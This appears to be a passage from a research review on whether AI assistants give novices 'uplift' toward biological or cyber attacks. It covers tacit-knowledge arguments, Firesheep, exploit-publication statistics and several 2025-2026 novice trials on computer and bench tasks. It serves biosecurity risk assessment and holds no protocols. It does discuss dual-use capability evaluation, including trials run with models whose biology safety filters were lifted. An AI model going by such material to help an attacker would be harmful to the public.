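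When the physician and biosecurity researcher Amesh Adalja lectured on how feasible biological weapons were, someone in the audience would almost always ask why no large attack had happened. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) admits that he had never found his own answer satisfactory. He had already been telling audiences about tacit knowledge, which he credits to Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book persuaded him that it was a bigger obstacle than he had thought. The need for tacit knowledge is a plausible explanation for the absence of large attacks, although a lack of willing attackers could also explain it.

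The split between skill and management matters a good deal for AI, because no amount of unwritten advice from an assistant can make a frightened scientist report a failure. But if an assistant lets one person do the work of several, that person has no rival departments to deal with and nobody to hide results from. A lone user therefore avoids many of the problems that ruined these programmes, though they also have no colleagues to catch mistakes.

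### RAND's case against the tacit barrier

The most direct criticism of this tradition is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published on 31 December 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have wrongly treated tacit knowledge as a safeguard, and that developers should stop presuming it is one.

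Part of Brent and McKelvey's evidence is historical. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, explains how they use the case of Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training, but he taught himself from the internet to carry out difficult chemical work and kept a log of it. Written instructions were not enough for him either. He had to choose between alternatives, cope with shortages and deal with one unexpected problem after another, which he managed through persistence, without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey hold that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

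They use such cases to break "tacit knowledge" down into separate abilities, such as solving problems as they arise, and argue that a language model can give advice on each. They then question three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task in virology and judge the guidance accurate. They conclude that models of that generation could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

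Breaking tacit knowledge into parts is an advance, because the term has often served as an untestable label for whatever went wrong. Much of the know-how in the histories could be written down, including the Iranian technicians' habit once somebody had noticed it. But by Brent and McKelvey's definition, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone puts it into words. Showing that an AI can describe part of a skill therefore proves that this part was never tacit in their sense. It doesn't show how much of the skill remains undescribed, or whether that remainder is what makes beginners fail.

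Breivik's case is also awkward as evidence about AI, since he had none. It shows that at least one determined amateur could succeed with published material and the internet, so some members of a control group might succeed too. His case is well known because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up, so we can't infer from his success how likely it was. His work was chemistry, and the claim that it was harder than handling viruses is two authors' judgement about tasks that go wrong in different ways. The conversations with AI models tested only what the models wrote. Testing whether a beginner could follow it takes a trial with people at the bench.

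Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had answered the general argument before RAND published it. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she discussed whether AI would make the work much easier. George Mason University (2024) summarises her view as being that new tools don't remove the barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

That is truer of new tools than of those now sold ready-made, such as the TEA laser. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and now takes a bought machine and some training. A barrier that held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s may have shrunk a lot without help from AI, and historical cases can't show by how much.

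According to the University of Virginia commentary, AI might lower the barrier, or it might only make the written part of the work look deceptively easy. Experts brought together by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) in January 2026 said tacit knowledge is one reason AI's effect in biology is hard to measure. Some people find the need for tacit knowledge reassuring, but it also makes it hard to find out whether that reassurance is justified. The experts also thought that testing was falling behind what the most advanced models could do.

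### Few programmes, and most of them secret

MacKenzie and Spinardi listed nine countries that had built nuclear weapons or were widely thought to have done so. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had five main biological cases. With so few cases, one unusual leader or one air raid can change the pattern. The cases also aren't independent, because each later nuclear programme knew from the start that a bomb was possible and roughly which routes had worked. This alone saved it from chasing several dead ends. Dobson said the same of his own team, which knew a bomb could be built, while the Manhattan Project scientists could only hope so.

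Secrecy distorts the sample in both directions, because it hides successes, failures and foreign help. Outsiders know Iraq's nuclear programme in detail because Iraq lost a war and inspectors went through the files, but they know much less about Israel's, which succeeded. Every nuclear programme after China's was covert, and reports of foreign help are common and hard to check, so a country that seems to have reinvented the bomb from documents may have had secret help from abroad. In biology, a small group that gave up early would usually leave no trace, and one that succeeded but never used the result might leave none either. Failures by well-funded programmes make up much of the record partly because those programmes were large enough for defectors and investigators to expose.

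No case compares a team that had only the blueprints with a similar team that also had an experienced adviser. Britain and the Soviet Union come closest, but they differed in money, urgency and much else. The Nth Country Experiment was run under better-controlled conditions than any of the historical programmes, but it had only one team, so it can't show what difference a teacher would have made.

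The histories also measure success by what governments wanted. A state usually wants an arsenal that its generals can rely on, while a terrorist might accept a weapon that works badly or only some of the time. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen nuclear material could build a crude bomb from public information. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, still calling this possible but saying that the work was unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the later analysis. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to build a crude bomb this way, and they admitted that they couldn't rule it out.

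## Ready-made hacking tools before AI

In computer security, unlike in nuclear weapons design, people have often turned a published technique into a program that anyone can download and run. These tools let us see what happens when the knowledge stays the same but using it takes almost no work.

*Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how a method for attacking websites typically reaches "script kiddies", who run scripts, or short programs, without understanding them. A skilled hacker discovers the method and keeps it secret while vulnerable sites are plentiful. When those run short, the hacker sells the method or publishes it to gain a reputation. Others then add it to popular kits, which script kiddies use on the remaining sites after the experts have mostly moved on, often causing a second wave of break-ins. Schneier says the number of potential attackers rose once such tools were widespread,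 though he gives no count.

### Firesheep

On 24 October 2010, the software developer Eric Butler and the security consultant Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, at a hacker conference in San Diego. Many websites then encrypted the password when someone logged in, but not the rest of the session. Anyone on the same open wireless network could take over that person's account, and Firesheep reduced this to a few clicks. *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption* (Prince, 2010) reported that Butler and Gallagher wanted to draw attention to the missing encryption.

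Krebs (2010) quoted a researcher who said the add-on "doesn't do anything new" and that people had been discussing this kind of attack since at least 2003. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) noted that other tools for the attack already existed and that this one was simply easier to use. The day after the release, the developer Simon Willison (2010) wrote that the attack had always been possible but "it's never been made easy before".

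People downloaded Firesheep more than 104,000 times in the first 24 hours, according to HITB's *Firesheep's a Huge Hit with Amateur Hackers*, and more than 500,000 times in a week, according to Softpedia's *GitHub Goes HTTPS Only*. The following year PLANADVISER's *I'll Have a Latte, One Sugar, and No Hacker, Please* cited a New York Times figure of over a million.

These are counts of downloads, and we don't know how many led to a hijacked account. A student reporter at the Daily Bruin (2010) tried the tool on two campus networks and captured no login but their own. In Network Computing's *Releasing Firesheep*, the reviewer got into his wife's Facebook account after three minutes spent downloading and installing the tool. Both were beginners in the sense that the tool did the work for them. Many other downloaders were presumably just curious, and some were checking their own websites, a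 use that Butler stressed in *Firesheep, a week later*.

### Did it make websites encrypt?

The best evidence that Firesheep changed anything comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In *Sidejack Prevention*, posted the week Firesheep was released, GitHub named the tool, admitted that its site had been open to the attack and announced a fix. It soon extended encryption to every page, as *Sidejack Prevention Phase 2* explains. GitHub had left a long-known weakness open, then closed it within days of Firesheep's release, so it's hard to think of another cause.

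The evidence is weaker for the larger sites. Facebook began offering encryption throughout the site on 26 January 2011, three months after the release, and only to users who switched it on. But two days after Firesheep came out, a spokesman had said that Facebook was already testing this and hoped to offer it "in the coming months", according to SC Magazine's *Firefox add-on allows session hijacking of popular sites*. The tool may have sped Facebook up or made no difference. Google's Gmail had made encryption the default in January 2010, before Firesheep existed. Butler himself mentions this in *Firesheep, three weeks later*, along with a list of sites that had taken steps since the release, including Dropbox. He was less impressed by Microsoft's Hotmail, which had made encryption optional, because more than 300 million users would have to find out about the setting and turn it on.

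Senator Charles Schumer called on Amazon, Twitter and other large sites to encrypt their pages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Senator Schumer Calls for Increased Public WiFi Security* mentioned Firesheep in explaining why. Users could also partly protect themselves by using encryption where sites offered it. A post that Esguerra co-wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people who didn't use it were at risk even on those sites.

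Still, encrypted pages did not overtake unencrypted ones across the web until about 2018, after the certificates that sites need for encryption had become much cheaper. Firesheep had little to do with that. A better test of its effect would have compared the 26 sites it covered with similar sites it left out. Butler and Gallagher had picked many of the 26 because they used those sites themselves, which has little to do with how ready a site was to encrypt. Even that comparison would miss Firesheep's effect on any left-out site that began encrypting because of the publicity.

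### Attacks after the code is out

Firesheep is one case, and nobody counted the attacks made with it. Much larger datasets exist for ordinary software flaws. When someone discloses a flaw, others may publish exploit code, a working program that takes advantage of it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public exploit code as a measure of the supply of attack technology and real attacks as a measure of its use. The two are only loosely linked, because many published exploits never appear in attacks and many attackers use unpublished code.

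In 2018, the research firm Cyentia Institute analysed 94,597 disclosed flaws for *Prioritization to Prediction*. About 22% had public exploit code, but sensors had detected attacks on fewer than 2%. Flaws with public code were seven times as likely to be attacked as those without, at roughly 5% against 0.8%. Most flaws with public code therefore had no observed attacks. The daily volume of attacks on a flaw rose 100- to 1,000-fold after its exploit code was published.

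Part of that jump may come from better detection, as Cyentia itself pointed out. Security products recognise an attack by its signature, a description of what to look for, and engineers can write a signature more easily when they have the exploit code. Attackers may have been active before the code came out, when the sensors couldn't detect them.

Its follow-up, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, published in 2021, covered 59,695 flaws disclosed from 2017 to 2020. About a third of the flaws that attackers used had public code. Those flaws accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations. Fewer than 0.2% of all detections came on the day a signature was installed. Many should have come then if attacks had already been going on undetected, so late signatures can't explain most of the activity.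 They might explain some first sightings, since 17% of the flaws showed attacks on that day.

The bigger problem is that popular and dangerous flaws attract both published code and attacks. Researchers and criminals have the same reasons to work on a flaw that gives full control of a widely used program. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public code for 4.07% of low-severity flaws and 13.94% of critical ones. When Cyentia made its comparison fairer by including only flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, the 15-fold difference grew to nearly 30-fold. This accounts for what the flaws let an attacker do, but not for how many people use the software or how valuable the victims are. A clean test would publish code for a randomly chosen half of a set of similar flaws, but there are good reasons why nobody will run it.

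Following the same flaws over time avoids some of this, because each flaw is compared with itself. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before the public knew of them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Bilge and Dumitras could also search old download records for malicious files that nobody had recognised at the time, so their results depended less on when signatures appeared. But 18 flaws is a small sample, and attackers learn from disclosure that a flaw exists and that a patch may soon close it, which makes the effect of published exploit code hard to isolate. In earlier research covered by *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), half of the 3,164 flaws with public exploit code had it within two days, although a few much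 slower cases raised the average to 91 days.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015), a study of 960 companies based on 2.4 billion security alerts, gives a less alarming picture. It compared flaws announced immediately to everyone with flaws first reported privately. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but the attacks also stopped sooner, so the total number was about the same. In a post for the LSE, Ransbotham and Mitra suggested that defenders also react faster to a public announcement, after which attackers move on. These findings are compatible with Cyentia's 15-fold figure, which compares flaws with and without code rather than two ways of announcing a flaw. They show that a sharp early rise in attacks needn't mean more attacks overall.

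### Who was using the tools

None of these studies can be used to distinguish beginners from professionals. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) tried to do so in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, using four years of records from about 50 honeypots (decoy computers that record attacks) in 30 countries. They looked for traces of Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits that security testers use and that many people regarded as the script kiddie's favourite tool. They expected word of each new exploit to spread among beginners, so that attacks would peak after a day or two and then tail off over days or weeks. Instead, they saw bursts that ended within one or two days, and some attackers used an exploit before its official release. They concluded that well-organised people were watching for new releases and immediately trying them on machines all over the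 world.

If they are right, packaging helped people who already had skill at least as much as people who had none. But their method favoured that result. To separate Metasploit from other traffic, their main filter kept only groups of attacks that peaked within five days of a release, so it discarded any that built up more slowly. A looser filter, which ignored the date of the peak, also found a burst, but it added only 80 groups to the roughly 2,000 they already had. Their honeypots also mostly caught scans of the whole internet, so they would have missed a teenager attacking one chosen website.

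### Whether releasing tools helps defenders

People in computer security have argued for decades about when to tell the public about software flaws. Stewart and Cross (2013), in *Lessons Learned*, describe two camps. Supporters of full disclosure want everyone to know about a flaw immediately, so that users can protect themselves and the software's maker can't ignore it. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want the maker to be told first and to have an update ready before the public learns of the flaw.

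Stewart and Cross describe a researcher who posted technical details of a flaw in a document reader in 2009 to help people detect attacks. Widespread attacks began immediately, many days before an update was available. In a second case, the finder and the software's maker kept the flaw quiet until the update was ready, and the details of the exploit stayed private afterwards. Attacks never grew much, although the maker had rated the flaw as very likely to be exploited. Stewart and Cross chose these examples, and Stewart worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in hearing about flaws first. Still, the contrast is at least consistent with the larger studies.

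Cyentia tested two of the arguments for early release. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average. Organisations didn't fix those flaws any faster (63 days on average, compared with 53 when the patch came first), and signatures arrived later. Cyentia concluded that early release harms defenders and that it had ruled out every other explanation for the shift. That goes too far, because the flaws themselves may have been different. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the work and supplied much of the data.

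Cyentia also measured how quickly customers install a fix, whereas Firesheep's defenders argued that some companies won't produce one until someone embarrasses them. GitHub's response supports that argument. Firesheep is close to the best possible case for release, since websites had ignored the problem for years and each could fix it on its own servers without waiting for millions of users to update. Even so, people in cafés were at risk until the websites fixed it, which is roughly why Network Computing called the release the "right intention, wrong action".

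Defenders can also use published exploit code directly. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) turns exploits into rules for detecting attacks. For 33 of the 45 flaws tested, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before the first detection rule was published, and both defenders and attackers could have used it during that time.

### A fixed tool and code written for the case at hand

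Firesheep is a clear example of execution help. It contained no new knowledge, but it let people who downloaded it carry out an attack that had previously required some technical understanding. So if beginners with AI succeed at something they couldn't do before, that isn't by itself evidence that the AI has discovered anything. Hundreds of thousands of people also learned from the publicity that the attack existed, which is closer to retrieval help, and the download figures can't be used to separate the two effects.

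But Firesheep did only one thing, and only on 26 sites. Once GitHub encrypted its pages, the tool stopped working there, and users who didn't understand how it worked couldn't adapt it. The Daily Bruin's reporter had much the same problem. People with some programming ability could do more if they had the source code. Copycat versions of Mirai, a program that hijacked internet-connected devices, followed after its code became public in 2016, according to SecurityWeek.

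A coding assistant can do that adapting for someone who can't program, even in cases that no toolmaker thought of. Some AI products are closer to Firesheep. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vakaris Noreika of the security company Nord Security describes AI attack tools as often turnkey products that need no customising.

A control group with internet access can download ready-made tools. If a tool already does the whole task, the control group may do nearly as well as the AI group, and the trial will show little uplift even if the assistant is very capable. Uplift should be larger when the available tools almost do the task but need changing. Researchers therefore need to report which tools existed for their task and whether the control group found them.

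A reader commenting on Schneier's essay argued that a huge increase in script kiddies doesn't matter, because defences that stop one of them will stop them all. That is reasonable if they all run the same program, but much less safe to assume if AI assistants write a different program for each of them.

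## Beginners with AI in biology, on a computer and at the bench

A beginner can download a laboratory method as easily as Firesheep, but still has to carry out the steps. Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners with biology. In one, beginners answered questions and solved problems on a computer, and those with AI did far better. In the other, they worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and about as many finished without AI as with it. Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so model quality alone can't explain the difference.

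### Eight sets of problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. These ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task. Some of the 57 already had experience of testing AI models or writing prompts for them.

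The AI group could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group had ordinary web search with the AI summaries turned off. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for many of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers in the AI group divided by the same ratio in the control group. After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many right answers. This is a large improvement by either measure, but beginners with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong. *Artificial intelligence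 and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, repeats that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies.

Scores were low partly because, in several question sets, participants had to pick out every true statement in a list, and an answer counted only if the whole selection was right. The AI group was also ahead on a more lenient measure, which counted how many selections a participant would have to change to reach the correct answer.

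The gain from AI varied considerably. On a test of practical problems in virology, the AI group scored 27.7% and the control group 5.1%. On a test of working safely and effectively with disease-causing organisms, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The widest gap was on one of three coding tasks, where people with AI averaged 77.8% and people without it 16.7%. On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

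### Ahead of experts and behind the models

Four of the eight sets had scores from human experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the virology problems, for instance, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts. The experts scored higher on a test of basic molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

The test conditions favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI or ask colleagues. But extra time can't be the main reason novices with AI did well, because novices without AI also had extra time and scored far below the experts.

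The models often did better without a beginner involved. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost double the score of beginners using such models. Beginners with AI did better than the best model alone on a set of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% against 21.1%. But a few participants found some of those questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

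Many beginners would therefore have done better by copying out the best model's answer, if they had known which model was best. About 83% of those with AI tried to check what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Although these habits are sensible, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Much of the uplift in this study is therefore the models' own ability, minus whatever was lost when beginners handled the answers. A real user would also benefit from that ability, but the score doesn't measure whether the person could have put the answer to use.

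It is also unclear how the AI helped. Participants most often named explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% named spotting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues analysed what participants had written, they estimated that AI access raised the share of responses containing a major correction by 37 percentage points, while independent research and explanation hardly changed. They suggest that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does, which would make the AI's contribution mainly execution help.

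That conclusion needs more support. The 95% interval for the 37 points runs from about 6 to 67, and language models labelled the responses. In the unadjusted counts, 17% of participants with AI and 10% of those without made at least one major correction. The researchers warn against using those counts to compare the groups, but the difference is much smaller than the headline estimate.

### When everyone has the paper

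On the longest task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper the task was based on and two hours to study it. Participants then had up to 11 hours to work through six parts in order. This resembles the invented textbook experiment near the start of this reference, where an advantage from finding information should shrink once both groups have the source.

The AI group had no advantage on the set where every participant was given the paper. The control group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group was ahead on the other seven sets. The researchers think the paper explains the result, since participants only had to interpret it and no longer had to search the literature. Models working alone on the same task, without the paper, consistently found suitable literature, so the AI could have supplied roughly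 what the researchers gave everyone.

If they are right, the AI mostly helped people find a source and did less to help them understand it. A paper like this one is hard for a beginner to read, so if the assistant had explained it well, the AI group should have kept some advantage even after everyone had a copy.

The main reason for caution is that nobody attempted the same task without the paper, so the paper's effect has to be guessed from a comparison with quite different tasks. Only about 15 people took part, seven or eight in each group, so the study could have missed a sizeable advantage in either direction. Results also varied across the six parts, with the AI group doing significantly better on the fourth and the control group doing better on the second, third and fifth.

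The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part of the task, so they marked participants there on seven criteria instead of ten. Both groups had the same instructions, so this mainly spoils the comparison with the models. Refusals could have held the AI group back, since two of the four models tested alone on this task declined most or all of it. But across the whole study, about 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

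The coding tasks are the closest available comparison. They used similar numbers of the same kind of recruits, and the AI group was 61 points ahead on one of them. The recruits' background is therefore unlikely to explain why the AI group had no advantage on the longest task. But the coding tasks required working programs, which the models were good at writing, so the large uplift there may have come from help with execution. The supplied-paper result is the study's most suggestive evidence of help with retrieval, but it comes from one small comparison without a proper control.

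### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people to work with AI and the internet (77) or with the internet alone (76). Participants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological subject, so many already knew some biology.

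Participants came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were chosen to be harmless, and the tasks were not connected to each other. The researchers told participants what to achieve but left them to find a method, work out the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

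The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. The control group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and YouTube. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

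Hong and colleagues announced in advance that the main outcome would be completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). A test for an AI advantage showed no sign of one (P = 0.759).

| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
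| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial found no significant difference, but with only nine completions in total, this is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter as many completions with AI as without it to 2.6 times as many. The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, and they later estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

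Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had also expected more. Before the results came out, they predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for the group with AI.

### Starting sooner and getting further

People with AI did better on several of the smaller measures. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the control group, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control group.

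Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from reporting that one had started a task to finishing it. At every step except completing the DNA task, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reached a late step also counted at every earlier step of the same task, so a few persistent people can put a group ahead at five steps in a row. An analysis that accounted for this put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

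After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is less trustworthy than one announced beforehand, but it uses much more of the data than a count of nine completions does. The best guess seems to be that AI helps modestly.

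Everyone had to find a method from scratch, so AI could have helped a lot with retrieval, and AI users did start more of the tasks. But encouragement can lead people to start a task as much as knowledge can. On the DNA task, AI gave participants the confidence to ask for materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. On the cell-growing task, AI seems to have helped more with execution, because the AI group succeeded in fewer tries.

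Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning, taken at the end of the trial, had roughly 1.9 times the odds of having grown cells successfully. AI access had a similar association, with about 1.8 times the odds.

The researchers acknowledge that participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and that the DNA task was simpler than the real thing. Participants could also choose what to work on, and some tasks opened only after they had passed others, so results for a single task mix the effect of AI with the effect of those choices. The control group could read online forums but not post on them, and couldn't email or message anyone. This kept the comparison clean, but it left AI as the only source that could answer a question, whereas outside the trial a beginner might know a biologist who could help.

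### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier and much smaller study from the Los Alamos laboratory. Its ten participants were employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, they had to insert supplied DNA into cells, grow the cells and get them to make a harmless protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

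On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI completed all three days, compared with three of the five with AI. Counting second attempts, three people without AI and four with it completed them. Tests with an instrument then detected the protein in two samples from the control group and three from the AI group. These differences are far too small to rule out chance.

The study is also hard to interpret as a test of AI because an expert stepped in when people got stuck. The expert tried not to give away the next step, but some of those who finished may have needed the expert's help. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the work as a pilot to find out whether such uplift can be measured.

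The researchers' observations are more useful than their quantitative results. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. People found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the button problem, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the experiment down.

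Two people, one from each group, passed every daily check and still had no detectable protein at the end. The checks mostly tested whether cells had grown, which doesn't show that they were making protein. The Glasgow physicists had the same problem with sapphire, where a poor measurement looked like a good one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future studies should use tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can finish, to leave room for AI to make a difference. But as the trial in Massachusetts shows, if hardly anyone with AI finishes either, the number of people who finish is not very informative. The Los Alamos group also suggested scoring each stage separately and letting people who fail one stage attempt the next, which avoids part of this problem.

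### Why the screen and the bench differ

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two 2026 studies, because their ranges for the effect of AI barely meet. The bench trial's range goes up to about a 2.6-fold increase in completions, and the computer study's range starts at about 2.6. The first figure is a ratio of percentages and the second a ratio of odds, but the two are close when few people succeed. The studies may still not really disagree, because they counted different things. On the computer, each question was a separate chance to succeed, whereas the main outcome at the bench required success in three demanding tasks, each with many steps.

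The more basic difference is that on a computer, a model could write the complete answer for the beginner to hand in. At the bench, somebody still had to carry out the procedure, which the models could not do. Zhang and colleagues write that AI may be lowering the barriers of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge that have held back biological weapons. Their tests support the claim about expertise, at least in written form, but can't support the one about hands-on skill because nobody in the study did any laboratory work.

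Hands-on skill doesn't fully explain the results either. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and judging by eye whether cells look healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a teacher. But more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher or AI. Far fewer people in either group completed the DNA task, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right pieces and materials from a list.

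YouTube may partly explain why the uplift was not larger. Both groups rated it the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video can convey much of what Collins thought had to be shown, even to people who never meet the demonstrator. The control group therefore already had a source for the know-how that a text-based assistant is worst at conveying.

Another explanation is that the AI was often wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which reported a new analysis of the trial's chat transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already noticed this in the DNA task, where models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong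 materials, so even a beginner with perfect technique would have failed by following their advice.

This is surprising at first, because the same generation of models did so well on tests. One of the trial's researchers notes in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts wrote those questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that mattered. A beginner doesn't know which details matter, and may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. This is another example of Collins's mismatched salience. The novices in the computer study had an easier task because somebody had already written the question for them.

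Tests on a screen also tend to use tidier evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the figures in scientific papers may leave these out, because scientists choose those figures for clarity.

Mistakes also waste more time at the bench than in software, because feedback is slower. Cells take days to grow, and participants in the Massachusetts trial waited up to a day to learn whether they had assembled their DNA correctly. Wrong advice that would waste a minute of a programmer's time could waste several lab sessions. Overconfidence makes this worse. In the computer study, when novices with AI said they were 100% certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. That was better than the control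 group's 35%, but still a poor basis for starting a week-long experiment.

People may also have used the models badly. Although the AI group in the laboratory sent an average of 23 messages a day, 40% of its members never uploaded a picture, which is the obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. METR argues that a trial like this measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, so it may underestimate what practised users could achieve. The novices who scored below the models on the computer tests are a clear example of people getting less from a model than it can do.

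The laboratory evidence is less clear. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, and neither did those who uploaded more images. This seems to count against the idea that heavier use would have helped, but people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. The AI group's opinion of the tools fell between the second week and the eighth, while people in the control group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups were similarly frustrated with the work, so the AI users' disappointment was probably with the AI.

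The September review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. This is plausible. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but its participants all had too little experience for it to test the idea properly.

### Newer models and no newer trial

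All bench measurements so far used models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. For example, a newer model correctly recommended the pieces of DNA and the method of joining them that a mid-2025 model had got wrong. If bad advice was a large part of the beginners' difficulty, a repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift. This is still a prediction, because beginners would also need to ask the right questions and be able to carry out the advice.

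Tests of newer models working alone suggest that choosing the next step is still hard for them. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of working laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next, giving them only what the scientists had known at the time. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one.

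The same agents did better when Reilly and colleagues gave them a one-sentence hint, which suggests the agents had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. The laser builders needed a similar hint from someone who had seen the problem before. But the marking criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, and other scientists with the same records might reasonably have decided differently. These were also research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, which are harder to look up than the standard techniques the novices were trying to learn.

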